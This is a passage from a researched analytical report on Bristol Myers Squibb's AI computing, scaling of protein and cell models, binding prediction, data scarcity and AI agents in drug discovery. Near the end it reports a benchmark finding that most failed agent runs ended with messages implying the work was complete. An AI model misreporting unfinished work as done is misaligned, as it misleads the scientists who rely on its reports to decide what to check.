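### Weeks saved on targets

According to EMJ GOLD, BMS says AI agents now automate parts of choosing and validating targets and save its scientists weeks of manual work. Neither EMJ GOLD nor NVIDIA specifies how many weeks, or whether the saving is per target or per scientist.

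The claim is believable, because much of this work consists of gathering evidence from papers and databases. But a scientist who saves four weeks of reading doesn't necessarily start the next experiment four weeks sooner. Even if the whole project moved forward by four weeks, that would save less than 1% of the 117 months that Sertkaya and colleagues estimate for bringing a drug to market, so choosing better targets would matter much more than choosing them faster.

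### A 20% to 30% cut in time

Plenge's broadest claim is that AI tools have already cut the time BMS takes to make medicines for trials by 20% to 30%, which is the company's own estimate. He told Erman that the cut could reach 50% in the coming years, though this is still a hope.

Erman doesn't specify the point from which BMS measures the time or which earlier projects it used for comparison. The table applies the percentages to two published averages. The shorter is the length of the non-clinical stage assumed by Sertkaya and Berger, and the longer is the *DrugGym* figure for the time from the start of discovery to a candidate for animal testing.

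| Starting length | Saved at 20% | Saved at 30% | Saved at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.2 months | 6.2 months | 9.4 months | 15.6 months |
| 54 months | 10.8 months | 16.2 months | 27 months |

The current saving would be 5% to 8% of the shorter average time to bring a drug to market, and the hoped-for saving would be 13%. Such savings would be valuable to BMS, since each extra month of patent protection for a successful drug can be worth a great deal.

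The first SuperPOD had been running for 28 months when Plenge gave his figure. Few projects can have gone from idea to trial in that time, even with a 30% cut. His estimate must therefore be based on a few quick projects, on individual steps within projects, or on work that began before the machine arrived. Predict First had been spreading since 2021, so much of the saving may come from changes in working habits that needed only modest computers.

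The average would also look faster if BMS left out projects that stalled. Some projects that involve AI do fail. In October 2025, BMS dropped a drug from its partnership with Exscientia, an AI drug design company that is now part of Recursion, according to Fierce Biotech's *BMS removes 2 clinical programs from pipeline*.

### Separating the computer from everything else

BMS changed its data, software and staff while using the SuperPOD. In October 2025 it agreed to pool data on several thousand protein structures with other drugmakers to train a model called OpenFold3 (Fatima, 2025, *Bristol-Myers Squibb, Takeda, Astex Join AI Consortium to Train OpenFold3*). By August 2026 its chemists also had Bunsen, an agent from the software company Schrödinger that runs physics-based design programs, according to Drug Discovery and Development. A simple comparison of projects before and after 2024 therefore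 can't separate the SuperPOD's effect from the effects of these other changes.

BMS could separate the effect of newer models from the effect of more computing by repeating the same search. It would run old and new models with both a small and a large amount of computing, then make and test the top 100 molecules from each run. The figure of 100 is invented for illustration.

| Molecules that meet every goal, out of 100 | Small amount of computing | Ten times as much |
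|---|---|---|
| Old models and data | 10 | 12 |
| New models and data | 18 | 24 |

In this example, extra computing alone adds 2 good molecules, and better models and data alone add 8. Together they add 14, so the extra computing adds 6 once the models and data have improved. BMS could separate the effect of the models from that of the data in the same way. The company already has most of what it needs for a cheaper version of this comparison, because it can train models on results up to a certain date and test them on molecules its chemists made later.

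The effect of staff is harder to isolate, because skilled people choose better problems as well as running better models. BMS could measure it when it opens the new machine to all its scientists, which it plans to do in 2027. The company could give project teams access in random order, a few months apart, without changing the number of computational scientists on each team. It could then compare how many molecules the teams make, and how many months they take, to reach the same goal with and without the machine.

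## Do larger models predict biology and chemistry better?

Larger AI models usually do better at the task they train on, such as filling in missing parts of a protein. That improvement carries over fairly well to predicting protein shapes, but less reliably to predicting what a mutation does or how tightly a drug binds. Models of whole cells often do no better than simple arithmetic.

The companies that build and buy the machines are more confident that larger models help. Ben Mabey, Recursion's chief technology officer, told Kelleher that biology models "improve performance substantially as we scale our training with more data", as language models do. PharmTech's *Everything to Know about BMS & NVidia’s AI Supercomputer* (2026) presents the BMS machine as a way to run larger models without a matching rise in energy use. Eli Lilly wants to train models on millions of experiments, according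 to Indian Pharma Post's *Lilly and NVIDIA join forces to build world’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. These companies all sell the hardware or have spent heavily on it, so tests by outsiders are better evidence.

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's error falls as developers use more computation to train it. Researchers train models of several sizes on several budgets, take the best result for each budget and fit a curve. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses this form:

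error = a × computation^(−b)

Computation is the total number of operations in the training run. Researchers estimate a and b from their results, and a larger b means the error falls faster.

The error is usually the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. For proteins, a loss of 1.82 is equivalent to choosing among about six equally likely amino acids. Guessing at random among all 20 would give a loss of 3.

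Pourmirzaei, Esmaili and colleagues found in *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation* (2026) that b was 0.020 for a model that writes proteins one amino acid at a time. Ten times the computation therefore lowers the loss by 4.5%, since 10^(−0.020) is 0.955. They nearly doubled b, to 0.038, by replacing the 20 amino acids with 4,096 learned symbols that also reflect each amino acid's surroundings. A model that writes protein shapes in a similar code had a b of 0.049.

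| Training computation | Loss remaining if b = 0.020 | Loss remaining if b = 0.049 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 times | 95.5% | 89.3% |
| 100 times | 91.2% | 79.8% |
| 1,000 times | 87.1% | 71.3% |

Each tenfold increase in computation reduces the loss by a little less than the one before, although it adds ten times as much computation. The first step in the table adds 9 units, the second adds 90 and the third adds 900. Halving the loss would take about a million billion times as much computation at the lower value of b, and 1.4 million times as much at the higher value.

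A lower loss also doesn't guarantee better answers to a scientist's questions. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) cites an analysis of 46 practical tasks in which performance improved predictably with scale on only 39%. On the rest, performance rose and fell, got worse or showed no trend.

### Bigger models and protein shapes

The best evidence that larger models predict better comes from Biohub, a non-profit research organisation that develops the ESM C protein language models. It trained versions with 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters to fill in hidden amino acids. Researchers then tested how well they could use each model to predict contacts, the pairs of amino acids that touch when a protein folds.

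Accuracy rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in training computation. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* describes this as "non-diminishing returns to scale", but each further gain of that size takes ten times as much computation as the last.

Increasing model size also helped only because Biohub had more training data. The older ESM-2 family stopped improving at larger sizes. In *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a set of slides about Biohub's research, Yoo attributes this to ESM-2's training set of about 50 million sequences. Biohub trained ESM C on 2.8 billion.

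Biohub built ESMFold2, a program that predicts protein shapes, on top of the largest ESM C model. According to Yoo, its accuracy rises with the computation that went into the underlying language model. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that its predictions passed for 50% of antibodies attached to their targets on FoldBench, a set of recent structures chosen to be unlike older ones, compared with 47% for AlphaFold 3.

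Biohub (2026) also used ESMFold2 to design new proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology. In the laboratory, 36% to 88% of the small binding proteins attached to their targets, depending on the target, as did 15% to 29% of the antibody-like designs. Those rates are high for proteins designed from scratch by a computer, but they don't show how much of the success came from the model's size.

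A much smaller model, HyPLM-Flash, has since done better at predicting contacts. It has 652 million parameters, and an AI research agent trained it for the Chinese company Tencent. Lin, Zhou and Zhou (2026), in *HyPLM Technical Report*, compared their own model with 28 other protein models. It was the best at predicting contacts between amino acids far apart in the chain, ahead of the largest ESM C, whose training took 83 times as much computation.

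HyPLM-Flash had a data advantage because the team also trained it on 1.6 million protein structures near the end of training, some measured and some predicted by other programs. It scored 0.650 on one contact test, compared with 0.392 for an ESM-2 model of the same size. Structures may not be the only way to reach such a score, because a model called E1 scored 0.645 after training with groups of related proteins. Both results suggest that the right data can compensate for using far less computation.

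### Bigger models and mutations

Drug designers also need to know what happens when they change an amino acid. ProteinGym, the usual test, contains 217 sets of laboratory measurements of mutated proteins. A model ranks the mutations in each set from best to worst, and researchers compare its ranking with the measured one. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

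Lin, Zhou and Zhou report both the loss and the ProteinGym score for models of different sizes.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training computation (HyPLM-Flash = 1) | Loss on held-out proteins | ProteinGym score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyPLM-Flash | 0.65 | 1 | 1.698 | 0.409 |
| ESM-2 | 0.65 | 1.4 | 1.820 | 0.415 |
| ESM-2 | 3 | 6 | 1.667 | 0.406 |
| ESM C | 0.6 | 7.5 | 1.720 | 0.406 |
| ESM C | 6 | 83 | 1.414 | 0.409 |

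The largest ESM C model has an 18% lower loss than the smaller version but almost the same ProteinGym score. Score differences of 0.01 are well within the margin of error, so the table is better evidence that scores have stopped improving than that larger models are worse.

Some model families still improve with size. E1's score rises from 0.401 with 150 million parameters to 0.420 with 600 million, and DPLM's rises from 0.410 with 650 million to 0.423 with 3 billion. Among models that use only a protein's own sequence, the highest score is 0.458, from VespaG, which its developers trained specifically to predict the effects of mutations. The leading models overall combine a protein's shape with the sequences of related proteins. Evo 2, a very large model that learns from DNA, ranked near the bottom.

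An average ProteinGym score can also mislead, as the protein scientist Carlin points out, because ProteinGym combines very different kinds of experiment. HyPLM-Flash is better than the ESM-2 model of the same size at predicting how well an organism grows or survives, scoring 0.406 to ESM-2's 0.368, but worse at predicting binding, scoring 0.277 to 0.337. A company that designs antibodies would care more about binding.

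*Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a bigger model can do worse. A protein language model scores a mutation by comparing the probabilities it gives the new amino acid and the natural one. In an invented example, a medium-sized model gives the natural amino acid a probability of 50%, a harmless replacement 20% and a harmful one 0.1%, so the two replacements get clearly different scores.

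A larger model may assign a probability of 99.9% to the natural amino acid, perhaps because it has learned that protein very well. The other 19 amino acids then share the remaining 0.1%, so they all score very low and the scores hardly distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. A very small model instead rates nearly every change as acceptable.

Hou and colleagues found this pattern in 154 sets of experiments. Predictions were best when the model gave the natural amino acids a probability of about 30% on average. For PTEN, a protein that suppresses tumours, an ESM-2 model with 150 million parameters scored 0.55 at predicting how mutations affect cell growth. The versions with 8 million and 15 billion parameters both scored below 0.3. BMS would therefore do well to test several model sizes on each protein instead of assuming the largest is best.

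*A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that further scaling can improve these models substantially. It relies partly on evidence that loss keeps falling predictably with scale. The later results confirm this, but they also show that a lower loss isn't enough to make a model better at predicting biology and chemistry.

### Adding laboratory measurements

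Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson tested 14 versions of a model called AMPLIFY, each trained on the public protein sequences available in a different year from 2011 to 2024. More sequences did not steadily improve the score, which fell between 2018 and 2021 even though the database gained a billion sequences. The best version scored only 0.38. Results change when developers add measurements of the property they want to predict.

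The researchers then fitted a simple statistical model to AMPLIFY's output, using some of the laboratory results in each ProteinGym set. With 10% of the results, the score on the rest rose to 0.52, and with 80%, to about 0.675. These scores somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the training and test data could contain different mutations at the same position, which are easier to predict than mutations in a new part of the protein.

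The researchers avoided that problem in part of the study by training on some sections of a protein and testing on others. Adding measured sections still improved the predictions, while adding years of public sequences had no consistent effect. For one well-studied bacterial enzyme, training on a single experiment was about as useful as nearly a decade of growth in the public databases.

Model size may matter more once a company has laboratory measurements. The developer Profluent trained the largest of its ProGen3 models, which has 46 billion parameters, on 1.5 trillion amino acids. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* reports that larger versions produced working proteins from a wider range of families in laboratory tests and improved more with additional laboratory data. Laboratory data raised the largest model's correlation with measured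 results from 0.331 to 0.673, according to Profluent's *Introducing ProGen3*.

*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024) describes a similar pattern in ESM3, a model with 98 billion parameters. Its larger versions gained much more than its smaller ones from extra training to follow a designer's instructions. Both papers come from the models' developers, but they still offer the best argument for BMS's plan to train large models on its own data, because BMS has measurements that no public model was trained on.

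That argument is weaker for antibodies, where even the sequences are scarce. An antibody's binding site comes from two different protein chains, so a model needs training data that pairs the two chains from the same antibody. In *Data-optimal scaling of paired antibody language models*, Shafiei Neyestanak, Burbach and colleagues trained 15 models, using five model sizes and three amounts of data. They concluded that the supply of paired sequences limits such models more than computing power does.

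### Do models know how molecules bind?

Boltz-2 is a widely used model that predicts the shape of a protein with a small molecule attached and estimates how tightly the two bind. On certain targets, it is nearly as accurate as the best physics simulations, according to *FLOWR.root* (2025). *Decoding the dark proteome* (2025) reports that it is roughly 1,000 times as fast as physics-based methods.

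Boltz-2 also beats docking at picking out active molecules from a large set, according to the review *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026). Given one active and one inactive molecule chosen at random, Boltz-2 scores the active one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 58% to 65% for docking programs and 50% for guessing.

Other results in the review suggest that Boltz-2 doesn't work out binding from physics. Its scores hardly changed when the molecule was in a different position or when researchers altered the amino acids in the protein's binding site, though either change should affect how well a real drug binds. The reviewers think the model estimates binding from similar examples in its training data, and warn that it does poorly on unfamiliar proteins.

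Boltz-2 does more than copy its training examples. The scientist Xi Chen found that one molecule's binding values for two proteins had been swapped in a public database. Boltz-2 was trained on the wrong values but did not repeat the error.

*From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) compared Boltz-2 with a model that uses only the structure of the small molecule, on compounds from Sanofi's own drug projects. The two models agreed for only one of four proteins, the one for which the public structure database contained molecules similar to Sanofi's. For factor Xa, the target of the clot pill, both could identify strong binders but disagreed about the most and least active compounds. For the other two proteins, their predictions did not agree at all. The comparison doesn't show which model was right, but at least one must have been wrong much of the time.

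In *On fine-tuning Boltz-2 for protein-protein affinity prediction* (2025), King, Cornwall and colleagues adapted Boltz-2 to predict how tightly two proteins bind. It predicted the proteins' shapes accurately but did worse on binding strength than models that use only the proteins' sequences. Combining the two kinds of model gave better results, especially when the sequence model was weak.

Published scores can overstate how well binding models do on new problems, because the test molecules or proteins often appear in the training data. The developers of Hermes, a much lighter binding model, left Boltz-2 out of one comparison for that reason, and *Hermes* (2026) notes that most of the proteins in another were probably in Boltz-2's training data. Runs N' Poses is a fairer test of predicted shapes. It contains 2,687 proteins with attached molecules that became public after 30 September 2021,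 the training cutoff for several models, according to *TerraBind* (2026).

These studies compare models that differ in design and data as well as size, so they can't show how a larger version of Boltz-2 would perform. In these studies, Boltz-2 fails mostly on proteins and molecules unlike those in its training data. This matters for BMS because its CELMoDs are molecular glues, drugs that make two proteins stick together, and such drugs are rare in that data, according to the antiviral review.

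### Cell models against simple arithmetic

A model of a cell could help a company choose targets. Developers have trained foundation models such as scGPT and Geneformer on huge collections of measurements of the activity of thousands of genes in single cells. They hope the models can predict what a cell will do when a scientist switches off a gene, so that a company can try thousands of targets by computer.

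One simple alternative to a large model is to add up the effects of switching off each gene separately. If switching off gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units, and switching off gene B raises it by 1, this method predicts a rise of 3 units when both are off. For a gene that nobody has tested, an even simpler method predicts the average change seen in all earlier experiments.

In 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared five foundation models and two more specialised ones with simpler methods. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026) reports that none of the seven models was consistently better. *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?* (2026) reports that the models often failed to beat the plain average for genes they had not seen switched off.

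Newer tests have mostly had similar results. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) describes a linear method, which only adds and scales known effects, for applying results from one cell type to another. The method outperformed the AI models scGPT and State at this task. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that models that were good at sorting cells into types weren't necessarily good at predicting change, and that no design performed best on every dataset.

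Specialised models are starting to slightly outperform the additive method on some tests. In *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026), a model called PerturbedVAE scored 0.449 on pairs of switched-off genes, compared with 0.442 for the additive method. It also better captured how individual cells differ from one another, which the additive method can't do well.

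AI may be able to predict how cells respond, but a company that trained a bigger version of today's general cell models would be betting on an improvement that these tests haven't found. BMS should at least check any such model against addition before using it to choose a target.

### Measurements are scarcer than computing power

Biohub's 2.8 billion protein sequences outnumber the roughly 200,000 measured structures by about 14,000 to one. Data on drug molecules are even scarcer. The Sanofi projects described earlier each tested at most 1,015 compounds and took years.

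Computing power is plentiful compared with experimental data. At 16-bit precision and 40% of peak speed, BMS's new machine could repeat the training of the largest ESM C model in about three days, but it can't measure how a compound affects a liver cell.

The shortage matters most when a project moves beyond familiar molecules. Lin, Zhou and Zhou tested whether models could use measurements from one group of proteins to predict the effects of mutations in a different protein. Scores ranged from −0.30 to 0.38, where a negative score means the predicted ranking was partly backwards. None of the models was reliable, and their order means little because repeated runs of the same model could differ by 0.2.

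MedCity News' *The AI Drug Discovery Race Is Heating Up* makes a broader form of this objection. Andrew Ryscavage, who founded a biotechnology company, argues that AlphaFold succeeded because related protein sequences contain evidence of which amino acids touch. Images of diseased cells and patient records may show what a disease looks like without showing its cause, and a larger model can't recover information the data never contained. His argument fits the results for proteins and cells. It doesn't rule out cell models trained on experiments in which scientists change one gene at a time, because those data show cause and effect.

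### Four ways to get more data

Drugmakers' first answer is that they own data nobody else can use. BMS has results from decades of projects, including unpublished failures, which are useful because a model needs examples of molecules that don't work and the public record contains too few of them. BMS plans to use results from one site in models at another. Payal Sheth told NVIDIA that in the past "every project was treated differently", so lessons did not build up. But old data may not be ready for training, because laboratories may have measured the same property in different ways.

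Companies can also use federated learning to train a shared model without handing over their data. Each company trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends only the changes in the parameters to a coordinator, which averages them, weighted by each company's number of measurements. If training on one company's 1,000 measurements raises a parameter by 0.2, and training on another's 500 lowers it by 0.1, the weighted average is a rise of 0.1.

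Lilly offers models this way through its TuneLab platform, and BMS has joined other drugmakers in pooling protein structures to train OpenFold3. The method should help most when companies have studied different kinds of molecules. There is little public evidence yet of how much better the shared models are than those a large company could train alone.

A third source is simulated data, which a supercomputer can produce directly. HyPLM-Flash learned partly from protein structures that other AI models had predicted. A company could simulate how strongly thousands of molecules bind and train a faster model on the results. That model would also learn the simulation's mistakes, so chemists would still need to measure a sample of the molecules.

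The most direct answer is to run more experiments and use the model to help choose them. A laboratory tests the molecules for which the model's predictions are least certain, adds the results to the training data and repeats the cycle. Recursion runs more than 2 million experiments a week, and Mabey told Kelleher that AI gives the company "80% of the value with 40% of the wet lab work". He didn't explain how Recursion measures value. Lilly and Nvidia plan to link experiments and models around the clock at their joint laboratory, according to a summary on daily.dev.

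Other groups are producing data specifically for AI. Hermes was trained on data from DNA-encoded libraries. Each molecule in these libraries carries a DNA tag, so scientists can test enormous mixtures at once and read the tags to identify the molecules that bind to a target. Biohub, two US government agencies and other funders have committed nearly $2 billion to producing biological data for AI models. That is about 50 times the $40 million assumed earlier for BMS's hardware, which suggests that these funders think the shortage is in data rather than computing power.

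### Searching more molecules with the same model

BMS can also use the machine without training a larger model. NVIDIA says BMS researchers want to search "bigger chemical spaces", which means running an existing model on many more molecules. Recursion has already done this, using its first supercomputer and rented GPUs to predict protein targets for about 36 billion compounds in less than 30 days, or roughly 14,000 a second.

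A bigger search is only as good as the model's ability to reject bad molecules. The share of its choices that are real is

share that bind = binders found ÷ (binders found + non-binders passed by mistake)

Suppose a library has 10 billion molecules, of which 10,000 bind well enough to interest a chemist. The model finds 80% of them, or 8,000. The table shows what happens at different rates of false positives, which are non-binders the model passes by mistake. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

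| False-positive rate | False hits | Share of choices that bind | Binders expected if chemists test 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 million | 0.008% | 0.008 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 0.08% | 0.08 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 7.4% | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 44% | 44 |

Even if a model rejected 99.9% of non-binders, chemists would have to test about 1,250 of the molecules that passed to find one that works. Boltz-2's result in the screening test is far from the accuracy needed here. If an active molecule outscores an inactive one 75% of the time, the average active molecule ranks below a quarter of the inactive ones, or about 2.5 billion molecules in this library. Some active molecules will rank much higher than average, though, and chemists would look only at the very top of the list.

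If binders are equally common in a small library and a large one, the large one contains more of them, so chemists can set a stricter cut-off and still have enough molecules to test. But the model also has more chances to make extreme mistakes, and most of the added molecules will be unlike any that a laboratory has measured. If those mistakes fill the top of the list, a bigger search can produce worse candidates.

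Companies can reduce the problem by searching in stages. A fast model could cut the 10 billion molecules to the 10 million in the second row of the table, and a slower, more accurate one could rescore those. If the slower model needed 20 seconds per molecule on one GPU, BMS's 576 GPUs would take 11 years to score the whole library but only four days to score the shortlist. TerraBind speeds up this kind of model by including only the part of the protein around the binding site. The time for the main calculation grows with the cube of the number of pieces included, so halving that number cuts the time to an eighth.

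If the second model kept 80% of the binders and passed 1 in 100 of the remaining non-binders, about 6,400 binders and 100,000 false hits would be left. Chemists would then find one binder in every 17 molecules they tested, instead of one in 1,250. This assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both learned from the same data. The disagreements on Sanofi's compounds are encouraging because they suggest that a model of the protein and a model of the small molecule make different mistakes. Running both on a shortlist may be a better use of BMS's spare GPUs than adding another ten billion molecules to the library.

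## What can AI agents do in drug discovery?

BMS wants AI agents to do more of the work of choosing which models to run, preparing their inputs and judging the results. Agents can already run long computer searches and design proteins that work in the laboratory. But they fail many routine pharmacology tasks, and often report that they have finished when they haven't.

An agent's language model works inside software called a harness, which gives it tools, a memory and security rules, as Kerravala (2026) explains in *Nvidia bets on agentic AI to turbocharge biotech discovery*.

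### How an agent would rank targets

Suppose a scientist asks an agent for the ten best targets for a drug that prevents blood clots without causing bleeding. The agent first writes a plan, and it may divide the work among other agents. *MADDIE* (2026) describes one such system, which searches for drug molecules by computer. A central agent decides how the search proceeds and assigns tasks to four specialised agents. The central agent can open all the agents' files, while each specialist can open only its own.

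The agent next collects and reads papers on clotting proteins, notes the evidence for and against each protein, and records which paper each statement came from. Reading 300 papers of 10,000 tokens each with a 100-billion-parameter model would take 6 × 10^17 operations, at two operations per parameter per token. One Rubin GPU running at 20% of its 8-bit peak could do that in about three minutes.

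The agent then searches genetic data. It would move a protein up the list if some people are born without it and don't bleed badly. NVIDIA (2026) describes a workflow in which one program finds the variants in raw DNA sequences, an AI model scores their likely effects, and the agent ranks the genes most relevant to the disease. The agent might also compare gene activity in cells from patients and healthy people. NVIDIA says its software cuts the time needed to prepare data on 1.3 million cells from 52 minutes to 25 seconds. Such speedups matter because an agent often needs one result before it can choose the next step.

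For the ten most promising proteins, the agent uses a structure model to look for a pocket and a binding model to see whether a drug-like molecule might fit. This step uses most of the computing power. Trying 10,000 molecules on each protein, at the 20 seconds per molecule assumed earlier, takes 556 GPU-hours, more than 10,000 times as long as reading the papers.

Before reporting, the agent should check its results. It can test whether the binding model scores a known binder above a molecule known not to bind, and whether the cited papers support the claims. If a check fails, the agent has to repeat part of the work, which uses more computing power. The scientist then receives a ranked list of targets, with the evidence, the doubts and a suggested experiment for each.

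This one request would occupy all 576 GPUs in BMS's new machine for about an hour. If 100 scientists made similar requests on the same day, the machine would need about four days to answer them. Setting up each search used to take people hours or days, which limited the demand for computing, but an agent can start the next search immediately. "The more compute you have, the more agents you can spin out," Rory Kelleher of Nvidia told PharmaVoice.

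In August 2026, the investment research firm Citrini asked Anthropic's internal research model to design a set of proteins. According to the firm's account, *Citrini Therapeutics* (2026), the model started more than 300 sub-agents overnight and used more than 300 GPUs at once. It then sent the designs to a laboratory, as the firm had instructed.

### Nvidia's toolkit

A general-purpose agent may work out that it needs to predict a protein's shape but lack the instructions for running the program that does it. Nvidia released its BioNeMo Agent Toolkit in June 2026 to solve this problem, and BMS will use it on the new machine. The toolkit packages models such as Boltz-2 and OpenFold3 as services that an agent can call. Each comes with a "skill", a set of instructions that lists the model's purpose, required inputs, outputs and possible failures.

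A company can run these models on Nvidia's servers or its own. NVIDIA's *Build an AI Scientist for Life Science Discovery* recommends the company's own hardware when an agent calls the same model many times or the data should stay in place. Both conditions apply to a drugmaker searching its own compounds, so they justify BMS's purchase better than the language models do.

Nvidia tested the skills by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without them. It divided each task into steps and counted how many the agent completed correctly per token. The skills roughly doubled that number. An agent could double its score by getting the same steps right with half as many tokens, so the result shows that the skills made the agent more efficient, but not necessarily that they improved its science. In its guide, Nvidia warns that no automatic test can confirm that a hypothesis is correct, and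 tells users to check the biology before they rely on a docking score.

### Hybrid intelligence

BMS calls its plan for combining agents and staff "hybrid intelligence". Agents do complex, data-heavy tasks, while scientists set direction, interpret results and make decisions that need deep expertise, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Bristol Myers Squibb Expands Collaboration with Nvidia to Build AI Factory* (2026). Erin Davis of BMS told NVIDIA that each scientist could call on "an army of well-vetted, fully trained virtual scientists" with built-in knowledge of the company.

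Davis expects agents to be especially useful for learning from decisions across departments and drug programmes. An agent could read the records of 20 old projects before a new one starts, which a chemist rarely has time to do. She said people would still have to look for "caveats and gotchas". The agents' usefulness therefore depends on how often they are wrong and how quickly a scientist can spot the errors.

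### What Anthropic and Schrödinger supply

Anthropic supplies the general-purpose language model, Claude. Bristol Myers Squibb (2026) announced the agreement on 20 May and said that more than 30,000 employees would get access to Claude. BMS engineers will use Claude Code, a version that writes and runs software, and the company will connect Claude to its research, clinical and regulatory records.

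BMS committed more firmly to general access to Claude than to using it as a research agent. It said it "will evaluate the potential" for Claude to act as an agent in drug research, such as by searching decades of data for targets. Claude's use in writing is further along, since it already drafts regulatory reports from BMS trial data, according to Quartz (2026).

In October, BMS and Anthropic described a second use, planning early human trials. Michael Pourdehnad, who leads early clinical development for blood cancers and cell therapy at BMS, said one prompt to Claude produced a complete first analysis of different development plans, which normally takes people days. Claude also estimates each study's chance of success, but BMS can't judge how good these estimates are until enough of the trials have finished. *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光* reports that the companies plan to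 expand this work in 2027.

Schrödinger's agent, Bunsen, has a narrower job. Under an agreement announced on 5 August, BMS chemists will use it to plan and run Schrödinger's physics-based design programs and explain the results (Schrödinger, 2026). The deal also includes RetroSynth, which looks for practical ways to make a molecule from chemicals that suppliers already sell. Without that step, an agent could shortlist molecules that are hard to make.

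According to Pat Lorton, Schrödinger's chief technology officer, five years ago the company could list about 100 billion variants of a promising molecule in a weekly cycle and filter them down to about 50 for chemists to make. It now starts with trillions (Buntz, 2026, *Schrödinger-BMS collaboration centers on Bunsen for trillion-scale computational drug discovery*). Chemists still make about 50, so the benefit depends on whether the filters choose better ones.

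Only part of this work will run on the company's own machine. The current SuperPOD supports target identification, molecular design, medical imaging, clinical-data analysis and foundation-model training, according to Nvidia. Claude runs on outside computers because Anthropic doesn't let customers download it. Lorton said Bunsen can use either Claude or a downloadable language model running on a customer's own SuperPOD, but BMS has not announced which it will use. An agent based on Claude could still call models on the new machine, because Nvidia's toolkit can connect the agent to Nvidia hardware anywhere.

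### Designs that worked in the laboratory

The largest success so far is designing binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Anthropic gave Claude 15 targets and let it run open-source design programs and choose among the results. Claude produced at least one working design for 14 of the targets, and 22% to 35% of individual designs bound, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*. Specialists have historically needed weeks or months per target. However, binding is only an early requirement for a drug.

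Drug companies have tested agents on projects closer to their own work. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) announced partnerships with six organisations, including BMS, and gave laboratory results from three of the other five.

| Company | What Claude did | Laboratory result |
|---|---|---|
| Generate Biomedicines | Helped six scientists redesign a genetic instruction for a cell therapy against solid tumours | One design was about 70% shorter, and cells made about 10 times as many receptors |
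| Divergence Labs | Produced about 35,000 antibody designs for food allergy in about a month, with little supervision | 3 bound to the allergy antibody IgE, and 20 stripped it from immune cells, 3 of them better than the standard drug |
| BigHat Biosciences | Helped analyse tests of about 1,010 variants of its molecules over about ten weeks | The best version bound more than 10 times as tightly, and another candidate withstood 18°C more heat |

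*Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the first result as a tenfold increase in cell activity, but the tenfold increase was in the number of receptors. The cells did kill tumour cells more efficiently and stay active longer. At BigHat, people and Claude worked together, so the company would need a similar project without Claude to measure Claude’s share of the gain.

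Cody Tranbarger ran Mithril Medicine alone, using Claude as an AI agent to coordinate contracts, shipments and experiments at 11 outside laboratories. In less than 18 months, he took a treatment for a rare childhood muscle disease from an idea to encouraging first results in mice. Anthropic has since bought the company and expects human trials no earlier than late 2028.

Other tests have separated the agent's ideas from the experiments more clearly. Google's Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs and drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, and laboratories tested some of them on cancer cells. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that human experts guided the work and chose which proposals to test. The experiments support the proposals they chose, but don't show how good the agent's full list was.

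An agent is more useful if it can learn from a failed experiment. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) tested this with aptamers, short strands of genetic material that fold and stick to a target. After several rounds, tests showed that the selected strands also stuck to other targets. The agents used the raw sequencing data to trace the problem to a pattern the strands shared, then switched to strands with other structures, which restored the selectivity. A program that only maximised binding would have kept selecting strands that stuck to the wrong targets.

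### Tests that agents failed

Agents do worse when a task needs a series of correct decisions about drug data. *TxBench-PP* (2026) tested 11 language models in three harnesses on 100 tasks in preclinical pharmacology, the study of how a possible drug behaves before human trials. Each combination of model and harness had three attempts at every task. The best combination failed 122 of its 300 attempts.

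It passed 41 tasks all three times, which accounts for 123 of its 178 successes. On the other 59 tasks, it passed only 55 of 177 attempts (31%). Its failures were concentrated in certain tasks, and a scientist who got one good answer to such a task couldn't count on getting another. Running the agent three times and keeping the most common answer would help less than the overall pass rate suggests.

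*FrontierChallenge* (2026) tested agents on 97 longer workflows in six fields of science. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 87.9 out of 100, but completed only 20.6% of the workflows. A workflow passes only if all its results are complete and consistent, so an agent can score well on average and still fail most workflows. For example, if an agent had an independent 88% chance of meeting each of a job's 12 requirements, it would meet all 12 in about 22% of runs.

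In the same study, 75.5% of failed runs that used the Claude Code harness ended with a message implying that the work was complete. A scientist therefore can't use such a message to decide which results to check. The two benchmarks date from June and August 2026, so newer models may do better.

*From Benchmark to Bench*, which compared binding models on Sanofi's compounds, also tested an agent on nine real projects from GSK, Sanofi and AstraZeneca. The agent, MAGI, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to set goals, run design software and revise its strategy. For each project, the researchers showed MAGI a starting molecule and four related molecules that had been measured, but hid the compounds that chemists had made later. MAGI then ran five design rounds and chose about five molecules after each.

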